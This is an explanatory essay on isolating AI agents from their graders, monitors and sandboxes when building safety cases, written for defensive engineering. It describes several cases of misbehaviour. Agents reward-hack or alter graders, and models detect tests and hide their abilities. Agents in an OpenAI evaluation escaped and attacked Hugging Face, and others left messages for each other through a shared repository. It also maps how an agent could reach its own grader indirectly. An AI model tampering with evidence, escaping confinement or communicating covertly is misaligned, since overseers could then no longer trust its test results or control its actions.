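# Separating an AI model from the systems that test and restrain it in safety cases

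## What a safety case is and where the idea of separation comes from

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965, and later to carmakers, healthcare providers and builders of high-rise housing. AI developers took it up recently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, the UK AI Security Institute set out a research agenda on them in 2024, and OpenAI published guidelines for writing them in 2026.

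A safety case for an AI model usually rests on test results and on controls that limit what the model can do. If the model can alter the tests or the controls, they no longer support the safety case's conclusion. Separation means setting up the tests and controls so that the model cannot alter them.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a company wants an AI system to repair faults in its payroll software. The company claims that fewer than one repair in a hundred will cause a wrong payment. As evidence, it has the system repair 400 old faults and finds that none of the repairs causes a wrong payment. If the 400 trials are independent, this result puts the failure rate below about 0.75 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is within the claimed limit of 1 percent.

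The arithmetic alone does not establish the company's claim. The company also has to argue that the old faults resemble the ones the system will meet next year, that the checking program recognises wrong payments, that the version tested is the version in use, and that the recorded results reflect what the system did. These steps are the argument, and each needs evidence. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases sometimes leave the argument out. One example they criticise gives a piece of evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim.

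Feakins and colleagues also complain more broadly that much of the AI literature concentrates on the moment of deployment and bases the argument for a model's safety on the developer having tested it and found nothing wrong. In aerospace, by contrast, an engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are one step among many. Assurance engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt has gone further, criticising safety cases for their effect on how people reason and saying that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that gathering evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. On separation, their view seems right, because a model's access to its own tests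 can begin in training, long before anyone drafts a deployment argument, and can change whenever an engineer gives the model a new tool.

### The parts of an AI development system

A model is a program that developers train on data and that turns an input, such as text, into an output. The generating model is the one whose outputs or actions the safety case is about. Other models may work alongside it, for instance as checkers. A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when developers run it in a loop with tools, so that it can take an action such as running code, receive the result and act again. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. When the model's output contains a command to use a tool, known as a tool call, the harness passes the command to the tool and returns the result to the model.

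The command should run in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files and network connections it can reach. Some tasks require access to things outside the sandbox. To fetch the latest payroll code, for example, the agent may need a credential, a secret such as a token or key that gives whoever holds it access to a system. A server often can't distinguish an engineer using their key from an agent using the same key.

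A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then scores the work. The grader is part of the evaluation infrastructure, along with the tests, answer keys, logs and machines that produce evidence about the model. Developers also use scores in training. In reinforcement learning, they have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A model that learns reward hacking in training may continue it in the tests that the safety case relies on.

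Before the repaired payroll code goes live, it must pass a release gate, which is a check on code or a model before it moves to wider use. The gate might be an automatic test run, a digital signature or a manager's approval. More generally, an enforcement layer is a control outside the model that permits, blocks or stops its actions whatever the model outputs. One example is a network rule that drops every connection from the agent's sandbox to the salary database. An instruction to the agent to leave the database alone doesn't qualify, because it works only as long as the model follows it.

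Long before AI agents became a concern, engineers and accountants had worked out how to build such controls and how to judge whether they can be trusted.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly kept outsiders away from its machines and cleared every user to the level of the most secret file inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions about what would have to change. The panel was concerned about a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can write and run programs. Keeping outsiders away does not stop such a user. An AI agent is in much the same position, because its developer has given it an account and the ability to run code.

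The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a table whenever a program tries to access anything and then allows or refuses the attempt. The table has a row for every user or program that might act and a column for every file, program or device it might act on. Each cell lists what that user or program may do to that item: read, write, execute, or nothing. For the payroll agent, the cell under its working folder would contain "read, write" and the cell under the grader would be empty.

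Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the user can modify gives no protection. It must always be invoked. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The requirement that the check always run has an important consequence for AI systems. If some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The modern term for this apparatus is the trusted base. In a safety case, it is the set of components that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold, and every exemption adds to it.

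Anderson showed how Honeywell's HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system, failed. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for jobs such as input and output, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is treated as the checking mechanism, that mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams of testers had already broken into it. A harness can have the same fault. If it holds broad credentials and carries out whatever the model's output requests, the agent in effect has the harness's powers, and the limits on the agent's own account do little to restrain it.

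Those testers were "tiger teams", an early form of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a control fail. Anderson thought a team could find flaws by breaking in but could not prove a system secure. If a team failed, the system's security was still unknown, because the result depended so much on who was on the team. None of the known teams had failed to break in. The panel also doubted that anyone could add security to a finished system, and wanted it in the design from the start.

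The reference monitor concept assumes that users identify themselves reliably, that the hardware works, and that physical and communications security are in place. Anderson also wanted the compilers used to build the mechanism, the programs that turn source code into runnable code, to be certified free of hidden entrances or to have their output independently checked. A developer whose model writes part of the code for its own sandbox faces the same problem, because that code could contain a hidden entrance even if the sandbox behaves correctly on the day of a test.

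### Separation of duty

A reference monitor checks one attempt at a time, but some harm comes from a combination of steps that are each permissible. For example, a clerk may properly order goods or approve payment for them, but a clerk who does both can pay a supplier who does not exist. Accountants therefore divide the work so that one person orders, another records the delivery and a third pays.

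David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney brought this practice into computer security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military policy was mainly about keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that most businesses care more about integrity, meaning whether their records are correct. The textbook account *Commercial Security* summarizes their argument and describes separation of function as an important mechanism for protecting integrity. Under this rule, no single person may carry out a whole sequence of operations alone. The summary also includes checking records against the physical world, as when staff count the stock in the warehouse and see whether the total matches the computer's. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a three-day meeting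 held in October 1987 in response to the paper.

Both halves apply to AI development. An agent that writes a change should not also be able to approve it, even if writing and approving are each harmless on their own. A score, like a stock list, is a record that someone can check against what it describes, in this case by taking a sample of the agent's repairs and working out by hand whether the payments are correct.

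Separation of duty is most vulnerable to collusion, since two clerks who agree to cheat can defeat it. The practice assumes that recruiting a second person is difficult and risky. That assumption is weaker when one copy of a model checks another. Because the same training produced both copies, they can make the same mistake or approve the same bad change without communicating.

### Independent protection layers

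Process engineers came to separation by dealing with accidents, which can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a tank may have a level sensor that controls when a valve closes. If the sensor sticks, the valve stays open and the tank overflows. A high-level alarm would have helped, unless it used the same sensor. In that case, the sensor is a shared dependency, a component that two or more supposedly separate controls rely on.

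*Independent Protection Layer*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines the term as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from reaching its bad outcome without being impaired by the event that started it or by the action of any other layer. Independence is one of seven attributes the entry lists. A layer must also be functional, have integrity and be reliable, and its owner must validate, maintain and audit it, control access to it, and manage changes to it. Access control and change management are easy to neglect. For example, if an alarm has its own sensor when installed but a technician later rewires it to a shared sensor to save money, it loses its independence while the safety case still describes the old wiring.

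Engineers assess such layers using layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They take one pair of cause and consequence at a time and check whether the layers between them reduce the risk to a level the company accepts. AIChE's *LOPA* requires each layer to be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers' components. The pairing matters because layers can be independent for one cause but not for another. For example, if two alarms have separate sensors but share a power supply, one still works when the other's sensor sticks, but a power cut disables both.

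Nuclear regulators turned the idea into law. A reactor has a control system, which keeps power at the wanted level, and a protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and starts a shutdown. As of August 2026, Criterion 24 of the US *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* lets the two systems share a component, provided that if it fails or is taken out of service, what remains still meets every reliability, redundancy and independence requirement for the protection system. The same must hold if any single control component fails. People often summarise the criterion as a ban on shared parts, but the actual standard is more usable for an AI developer, since a sandbox and its monitor will nearly always share something, even if only a building or a cloud provider. The developer then has to show what is left when the shared part fails.

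Other criteria require the protection system to go to a safe state, or to one that the designers have shown to be acceptable, when it loses power or is disconnected. Operators must be able to test it while the reactor is running, and designers should use diverse components and principles of operation as far as practical. The rules also count several failures from a single occurrence as one failure, so three backups that one fire can destroy do not count as backups against fire.

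That fire is a common-cause failure, one event or flaw that defeats several controls at once. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, dates official concern about such failures to early 1969, when its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for them. The commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, adopted in 1971, listed systematic, simultaneous failures of redundant parts among the matters whose requirements were not yet sufficiently developed, and that item is still on the list 55 years later.

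Separation also costs money, and regulators do not demand it everywhere. In its guidance on small facilities that generate no power, such as research reactors, the NRC accepts that most can keep public risk acceptably low without separating the protection system from other subsystems. How much separation a system needs depends on what happens if it fails, so an AI model that sorts e-mail presumably needs less than one that rewrites its developer's security software.

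### When the thing under test can act on the test

An AI agent can be both the subject of a safety case and a possible attacker on the systems that test and restrain it. This differs from the earlier examples, since a reactor has no intentions and Anderson's malicious user was not the subject of a safety case. The agent may also be working, with tools and credentials, on the machines that produce the evidence about it. Even an agent that isn't hostile might tamper with that evidence through reward hacking, if altering the grader is an easier way to get a high score than doing the task.

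The payroll example shows how much this weakens a test result. Suppose a good system causes a wrong payment in one repair out of 10,000, and a bad one does so in one out of 50. The good system gets through 400 trials without an error about 96 percent of the time, compared with about 0.03 percent for the bad one. The good system is therefore roughly 3,000 times as likely to produce a clean result.

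Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the bad system alters the grader so that it reports no errors. The bad system then produces a clean result about 10 percent of the time, so a clean result in the same 400 trials favours the good system by less than ten to one. If *t* is the probability that a bad system fakes a clean result, the evidence can never favour the good system by more than 1/*t* to one, however many trials the company runs. The company would do better to work on reducing *t*, which is the purpose of separation.

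Anthropic described this worry early, in a 2024 set of hypothetical safety-case sketches for models more capable than any it then had. In the sketches, a developer cannot rule out that its model is able to sabotage the work around it. The model might slip flaws into software, mislead staff about experimental results, behave well or hide an ability whenever it recognises a test, or undermine the monitoring and grading it helps carry out. Anthropic called this a "recursive challenge" because the model could also sabotage the tests that would normally measure its tendency to sabotage.

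Some of the precautions in the sketches are forms of separation, though the sketches don't use that term. The imaginary developer avoids training the model against measurements that the safety case will need later, so that the model can't learn merely to satisfy those measurements. It uses a weaker model that has not set off any of the warning tests for sabotage to label the internal features that might reveal deception. The post did not present any of this as company policy, and its author thought that no sketch fully dealt with the risk. The scenario was a thought experiment in 2024, but it had become less hypothetical by July 2026, after agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

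Anthropic saw two ways to answer the challenge. A developer can show that its tests and monitoring would work even if the model tried to undermine them, or that the model is aligned well enough with its developers' intentions not to try. But evidence of alignment comes largely from testing the model's behaviour and inspecting its internals, and the developer has to protect those tests and inspections from the model too.

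## Stating the claim and mapping what the model can change

To protect its evidence, a developer has to know which tests and controls the safety claim depends on and which of them the model can access. Write access, the ability to change something, matters most. It makes a test result weaker evidence even if the model never uses it, because a reviewer who sees only the result cannot tell whether the model used that access.

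### What write access does to a test result

Suppose 20 percent of the systems a company builds are defective, and a test passes 95 percent of the sound systems and 5 percent of the defective ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 760 of the 800 sound ones pass, and so do 10 of the 200 defective ones. Of the 770 systems that pass, 10 are defective, so a system that has passed has a 1.3 percent chance of being defective.

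Now suppose the systems can write to the test results, and that a defective system that would have failed forces a pass 30 percent of the time. Of the 190 defective systems that would have failed, 57 now pass. This brings the number of defective systems that pass to 67, or 33.5 percent of all defective systems. In total, 827 systems pass, and the chance that a passing system is defective rises to 8.1 percent.

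A pass is weaker evidence that a system is sound when the model has write access. The difference can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Before the test, the odds are 4 to 1 that a system is sound. A pass multiplies those odds by the rate at which sound systems pass divided by the rate at which defective ones do. Without write access, that ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the odds become 76 to 1. With write access, it is 0.95/0.335, or about 2.8, and the odds become about 11 to 1.

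As with the payroll trials, repeating the test hardly helps if the system can alter all the results together. After three passes, the chance of a defect is still 8 percent. A failed test keeps most of its value as evidence. The chance that a failing system is defective is 83 percent without write access and 77 percent with it. Write access therefore weakens passes more than failures, and safety cases rely mainly on passes.

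The 30 percent figure is invented, and a real reviewer would seldom have one to replace it. At 10 percent, a pass leaves a 3.7 percent chance of a defect. At 100 percent, it leaves a 20.8 percent chance, slightly higher than before the test, because every defective system passes while a few sound ones fail. A reviewer who knows only that the system had write access cannot tell where in that range the chance of a defect falls. If the access is removed, the reviewer no longer has to guess how the system would behave and has an engineering question that people can check instead.

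A result the model may have altered should therefore be treated as invalid rather than as a bad score, because a bad score is still a measurement. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which describes test environments for agents that operate computers, treats a run as invalid if a check on the agent's isolation fails. Developers who adopt this rule should also report how many runs they discarded and why, since a high number suggests that the remaining runs may have unnoticed problems.

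### Integrity and validity

Separation ensures that nobody altered a test result (integrity), but not that the test measures what the claim is about (validity).

*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to separate coding agents from the programs that score them. Its strict definition of "verdict integrity" requires that the grader alone determine the outcome of an attempt. The agent's code must not be able to earn a pass by falsely reporting success or by submitting data designed to make the grader malfunction, even if that code controls the environment in which the tests run. A grader could meet this standard and still pass useless software.

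*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values under names and returns them on request. It delivered a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test. But the benchmark used predictable values, and the agent's program regenerated them for each read instead of storing them. This is reward hacking without any tampering, since the recorded passes were accurate.

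Krentsel and colleagues trace such failures to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. In this case, nobody had specified that the database must store whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the test conditions and the real world, where users do not supply predictable values ("model" here means a set of assumptions, not an AI model). A formal proof could show that the software meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions, but both gaps would remain. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify the gaps as closed in a changing world, and that developers should keep narrowing them with evidence from actual use.

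OpenAI found a validity problem in its evaluations of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in production. It concluded that evaluations should match real use in the length and mix of runs. Short tests can miss a failure that appears only after hours of work, even if their integrity is perfect.

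A model can also undermine validity through its own behaviour. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, notes that a capable agent may detect that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour or conceal its abilities. The grader then accurately records behaviour that will not continue after the test. Preventing the model from accessing the grader does not solve this problem.

### Whether evidence of good behaviour can replace separation

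Anthropic's 2024 sketches allowed a developer to rely on evidence that its model would not try to defeat the controls. People disagree about how much a developer can rely on such evidence.

In the Bayes example, the 30 percent is the chance that a defective system tries to force a pass, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. For instance, 60 percent might try and half of those might succeed. Evidence of good behaviour can justify a lower estimate for attempts, and separation lowers the success rate. Halving either has the same effect on the result, so in principle a developer could choose whichever is easier to reduce.

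In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It does not consider sandboxing sufficient either, citing the Hugging Face incident in July, and describes the arrangement as suited to the current state of alignment research. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep training offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that it did not specify which improvements would do so. Without such a criterion, an outsider cannot judge when the evidence of alignment has become strong enough.

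In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi argues that controls are a fine additional defence but not a medium-term or long-term answer to a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions. He thinks a developer who patches each incident and leaves the underlying tendency in place is sitting on a time bomb. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) partly supports this view. It accepts access controls as evidence for a safety case, especially if the developer regularly attacks them in tests, but says the argument will probably become much harder to sustain once models surpass people at software engineering and cybersecurity.

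The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler questioned whether the safety benefit of cutting AI data centres off from the internet would justify the burden for a company acting alone. He told *Fortune* that it would in effect mean moving research teams inside the data centres, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) recounts. OpenAI has since gone ahead with offline training, using stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, so at least one company has found the burden bearable. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described significant costs and delays from an earlier round of tightening in August.

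Incident reports cannot show how many systems would try, so the developer needs to estimate the number with tests that the model cannot alter. When OpenAI disclosed six cases of misaligned behaviour in September 2026, it said they did not show that such behaviour was frequent (RTTNews, *OpenAI Reports Six New Cases Of AI Models Showing Misaligned Behavior*, 2026). That may be right, but a safety case needs an upper limit on the frequency, and six selected cases do not provide one. Outside the tests of alignment, good behaviour and separation can partly substitute for each other, provided the safety case states which one it relies on.

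### Writing the claim with its assumptions

A safety claim has to describe its setting specifically enough for someone to notice when the setting changes. "The payroll agent is safe" is too vague. A better claim would be "Version 4 of the agent, working in its sandbox with the tools listed below, causes a wrong payment in fewer than one repair in a hundred, when a manager approves each repair before release." If the company updates the agent, adds a tool or drops the manager's approval, it needs a new claim.

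Similarly, OpenAI requires researchers to link every research job that runs a model as an agent to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

Then come the assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, and that outside experts should review the justifications. Developers commonly reason that if evaluators cannot get a model to do a dangerous task, it is probably safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions in that reasoning:

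- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are good proxies. If the model fails at the proxy, it must also be unable to do the dangerous task. An unexpected route to the harm that does not require the tested skill would break this assumption.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. They may not know the best method for doing so, or the model may underperform on purpose.

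According to the paper, these assumptions may be justifiable when the concern is misuse by people, whose skills and methods experts can study. They are much more doubtful when the concern is an AI system acting on its own, because it may find routes that no person has thought of. Predicting future models' abilities requires seven further assumptions, including that warning signs appear early enough for evaluators to catch them before the dangerous ability arrives.

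Barnett and Thiergart still want developers to run evaluations whose assumptions they cannot justify, because the results can be informative, but the developer should then draw no conclusion beyond the specific tests. They would also let regulators halt development if the justifications are inadequate. That goes much further than asking for disclosure, and a reader can agree that developers should list their assumptions without agreeing that regulators should have this power.

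Their list mostly concerns validity. A safety case that depends on separation needs assumptions about integrity as well. The payroll claim already required accurate records and an unchanged version of the system. Separation adds at least these:

- The agent cannot see the hidden tests.
- Apart from the agent's repair, which runs in a sandbox of its own, the grading machine runs no code that the agent can change.

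Each of these assumptions is narrow enough that an engineer could disprove it if it were false. The company should record what evidence supports each assumption, who is responsible for it, and which changes would require checking it again.

### Listing the assets and filling in the table

The next step is to list the assets, which are all the things that could make the claim false, or make a false claim look true, if someone altered them. The company can find them by working backwards from the evidence. The score came from a grader, which used hidden tests stored on a machine with its own settings. The company can then work forwards from the repair to the live payroll service, noting every check the repair goes through.

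Some assets are easy to overlook because they are records or rules. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), on the security of AI agents, argues that an agent proposing a change should not also control the approval policy, the logging configuration, the standard for judging test answers, or the register of remaining unknowns. The paper uses the term "self-attestation" for cases where an agent writes a repair, writes the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they are sufficient. The register needs protection because an agent that can delete an open question from it can make a safety case look complete.

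For each asset, the company then records four kinds of access:

- Read: the agent can see the asset. An agent that reads the answer key can score well without altering anything.
- Write: the agent can change, replace or delete the asset.
- Trigger: the agent can cause the asset to run or act, either at once or later.
- Approve: the agent's decision counts as permission for something else to happen.

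Suppose the agent has to fix a bug that miscalculates overtime. The company keeps a store of compiled libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that many programs share. To save time, it lets the agent add libraries to the store. The table of direct permissions might look like this:

| Asset | Read | Write | Trigger | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the payroll code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
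| Practice tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden tests and expected payments | No | No | No | No |
| Grader | No | No | By submitting a repair | No |
| Store of compiled libraries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Log of the agent's actions | No | No | No | No |
| Network rules for the sandbox | Yes | No | No | No |
| Key that signs releases | No | No | No | No |
| Release gate | No | No | By requesting release | No |
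| Live payroll service | No | No | No | No |

The practice tests can help the agent find the bug, but passing them is not evidence for the claim because the agent can edit them. The agent also affects what the log contains, since the harness writes an entry whenever the agent acts, but the agent cannot delete or rewrite entries.

A company that fills in the cells from its settings menus will get some of them wrong. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) assessed 13 configurations of three coding agents against 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that restricts ordinary file editing and a Build mode that does not. The agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes in both modes, because the restriction applied to one way of making a change and left others open. The Plan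 mode of another agent, Gemini CLI, removed most of the routes and left only 76 outcomes possible. Each write cell should therefore record whether the agent can change the asset by any means.

For the approve column, it helps to look, as Chen and colleagues do, for the smallest groups of participants that can bring about an outcome together. There is separation at that point if releasing new payroll code takes both the agent and a manager, but not if the agent can release it alone. Adding a second agent that can also release code alone does not increase the number who must agree.

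Each "yes" in the approve column should also name the action it permits. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) separates what an agent may approve from what another agent may access, and requires a further rule stating which approval opens which resource. Some approvals will not appear in any computer's permission settings. If a manager always follows a model's written recommendation, the table should record a "yes" for that model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks developers to pay particular attention to AI involvement in signing off training runs, allocating computing power and deciding on deployment.

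### Following indirect reach

The permissions table records what the agent can do to each asset, but not what other programs do with an asset after the agent has changed it. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping one diagram of who holds authority over what, which is all the table covers, and a second diagram of where information comes from and where it can flow.

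To find indirect reach, the company can draw the flow as arrows:

1. Draw an arrow from the agent to every asset it can write to.
2. Draw an arrow from each of those assets to every program or person that reads or runs it.
3. Draw an arrow from each of those programs or people to everything they can write to in turn.
4. Repeat the last two steps until no new asset appears.

For the payroll agent, an arrow runs from the agent to the store of compiled libraries. The grading machine takes libraries from the same store when it prepares to test a repair, so another arrow runs from the store to the grader, which writes the score. The agent can therefore influence its own score through the library store, even though every cell in the table is correct and the grader's row has "no" under write. The assumption that the grading machine runs no code the agent can change, apart from the repair itself,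 is false.

The company could give the grader its own library store, filled from a source that the agent cannot write to. It would then have to redraw the arrows, because an overnight job that copies new libraries from the old store to the new one would restore the agent's path to the grader.

One path from the agent to the grader has to remain, because the grader cannot score a repair it never receives. *Who Grades the Agent?* sets the goal of sending the agent's work to the grader through one defined channel and letting nothing else pass between them. The company can then concentrate its checks on that channel.

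Shared services can also connect agents that are supposed to work separately. Lu's example is a package service, which distributes software to many machines and could let one agent leave a message for another. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* reports that OpenAI found agents using an internal code repository to leave requests for other agents. A permissions table would have shown that each agent could use the repository, but not that the agents could communicate through it.

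A model can also affect things after its run ends. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build AI tools for biology, puts the agent and the scorer in separate environments and shuts down the agent's background processes before scoring, so that they can't keep changing the submission after the agent's time is up. The scorer also compares digital fingerprints of the submitted files before and after the evaluation and rejects any that have changed. Lu lists scheduled tasks, saved instructions and shared memory as other things that can outlast a run. Anything that can do so belongs on the map, with arrows to whatever it can affect later.

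The company should repeat the exercise for every agent involved, including those that prepare tests or review results. Lu warns that an agent's role does not determine whether it deserves trust. Lu also argues that neither the agents being evaluated nor those helping with the evaluation should be able to modify the surrounding controls.

An arrow on the map shows that influence is possible, not that tampering has occurred. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* uses the same kind of path, in which one agent writes to a resource and another reads it, as a deliberately cautious screen that produces false alarms. It notes that a path does not prove that any particular information travelled along it. The company can cut a path or explain in the safety case why it is harmless, but it should not omit a path from the map because nobody has seen the agent use it. If almost everything on the map is connected,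 the best remedy is probably to share fewer resources. Help Net Security reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when no task needs them.

### How the map changes from training to public release

OpenAI organises its safeguards into four layers: alignment, sandboxing, monitoring and system-level controls. Models undergo a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring in research, when alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain wider access. It expects the other layers to help if one fails, but whether they do depends on how far the layers overlap. Because the model's access differs at each stage, each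 stage needs its own map of what the model can change.

In training, the map has to include the model itself, with an arrow from the grader to the model's next version. The grader's scores shape that version, so an agent that alters its score also alters its successor. The research systems also change constantly. An OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom described thousands of researchers building, modifying and testing training environments, any of which might add a shared service. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend red-teaming every service that the model could interact with during training, including stores of cached web pages. They do not cover internal or external deployment.

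Evaluations need a separate map because evaluators sometimes relax a control to see what the model will do without it. Lu argues that when they do, the controls that prevent real harm must lie outside the boundary under test. The map should mark both this boundary and the outer one, and the safety case should explain how the relaxed conditions differ from those in which people will use the model.

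Many cells change from "no" to "yes" when the developer's own staff begin to use the model. OpenAI employees can give models access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An engineer who lends the payroll agent a credential may let it change something that the company had put out of its reach during testing. An AI developer's repositories may also contain the code for its graders and monitors, so a model doing routine work could change the software that will later test it or its successor. Internal use can therefore give a model more access to the evaluation infrastructure than training or public release does, when the developer has begun to rely more on evidence of alignment. The safety case should show that the developer collected that evidence on systems the model could not write to.

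After public release, the developer's test systems should be out of the model's reach, but the model now works on its users' files and accounts, which the developer cannot list in advance. Users also choose the settings. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex could bring about 53 percent of the possible outcomes without a second participant in the modes that require approval for some actions, and all of them in Full Access mode. The number of possible outcomes was nearly the same, at 597 in the approval modes and 599 in Full Access mode. A safety claim that relies on a person or a reviewing model to approve risky actions therefore covers only the approval modes, and a user can leave them by changing a setting.

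## Isolating the model's code and network access

Most paths from a code-writing agent to other systems begin in the environment where it runs its code. The developer decides how tightly to confine the code, which network connections it can make, and who can change those limits. Each restriction takes away something the agent could have used for legitimate work, so developers rarely choose the strictest option for all of them.

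### Processes, containers and virtual machines

The loosest arrangement is to run the agent's code as an ordinary process (a running program) on a machine that also does other work. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, keeps each process out of the others' memory and checks permissions when a process opens a file. If the payroll agent's code runs under its own user account, it can't open the grader's files, as long as someone has set the permissions correctly. But it can usually see which other programs are running, and it can use the machine's network connection. This arrangement protects mainly against accidents, such as a script that tries to delete the wrong folder. It puts almost no delay or limit on the agent's work, because a process starts instantly and can use every tool on the machine.

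Code in a container can access only the files and processes that the developer has put inside. If a payroll repair needs one folder, the developer can include only that folder. Containers also start quickly, so the developer can create a new one for each attempt, and nothing left over from one attempt affects the next. However, all containers on a machine share its kernel. Anderson considered 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too many to verify, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one machine uses only a fraction of them. A flaw in the part it does use can give code in one container control of the machine and every other container on it.

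A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machine and keeps it apart from the physical server. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the server. A virtual machine needs extra memory for the second operating system and is slower to start, which adds up when a training run involves a very large number of attempts. Lightweight virtual machines reduce this overhead by leaving out most of the devices that a normal computer has, which also leaves less code to attack.

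Developers can combine containers and virtual machines. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), OpenAI's current design for Linux places a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. The container limits which files and processes the code can reach, and the virtual machine prevents a program that escapes the container from automatically controlling the server. Virtual machines on the same server still share its hardware, so where agents must have no contact with each other, a developer can give each one its own server and accept that some server capacity will sit idle.

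Programs that process the agent's output need confining, as does the agent's own code. For example, the payroll agent might produce a spreadsheet of corrected payments that a separate program opens to write a summary. A malformed spreadsheet could make that program misbehave, and the program may have more access than the agent does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) extended the company's stronger isolation requirements to software that an attacker could compromise through the model's output.

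A virtual machine, however secure, doesn't protect systems that the developer deliberately gives the agent access to. If the developer puts a password for the live payroll database inside the machine, the agent can use it to get into the database without escaping.

### Network limits inside and outside the sandbox

The simplest place to limit network access is the sandbox. The software that runs the payroll agent's sandbox can allow connections to the store of compiled libraries and block all others. Engineers can tailor such a rule to each task, but an agent that gained control of the machine enforcing it could rewrite the rule.

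A developer can therefore set a further limit on the whole cluster, the group of machines on which many sandboxes run. A firewall on separate equipment might block every connection from the cluster to the internet, whichever program attempts it. This block stays in force even if a server in the cluster is compromised. It is cruder, though, because the firewall may be unable to identify which of fifty agents on a server made a request, and it can't easily give each agent different permissions.

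OpenAI adopted both kinds of limit after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the cluster's infrastructure. The company wants there to be "minimal, if any, paths outward" even if an agent compromises an entire cluster. Engineers have to spend time keeping the two sets of rules consistent. A task that needs a new destination fails until someone has changed both, and a researcher whose program can't connect may spend an afternoon finding out which layer blocked it. Generating both sets of rules from a single file would save much of that work, but one mistake in the file could then open both layers.

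A rule that blocks direct connections can miss indirect ones, such as the payroll agent's path to its grader through the library store, or a route to the internet through an internal service. OpenAI's new rules therefore bar high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive means through another system. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. Any such service is part of the trusted base, even if its function is minor.

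### How much of the internet to provide

Many tasks need material from outside the sandbox, and a developer has several ways to supply it.
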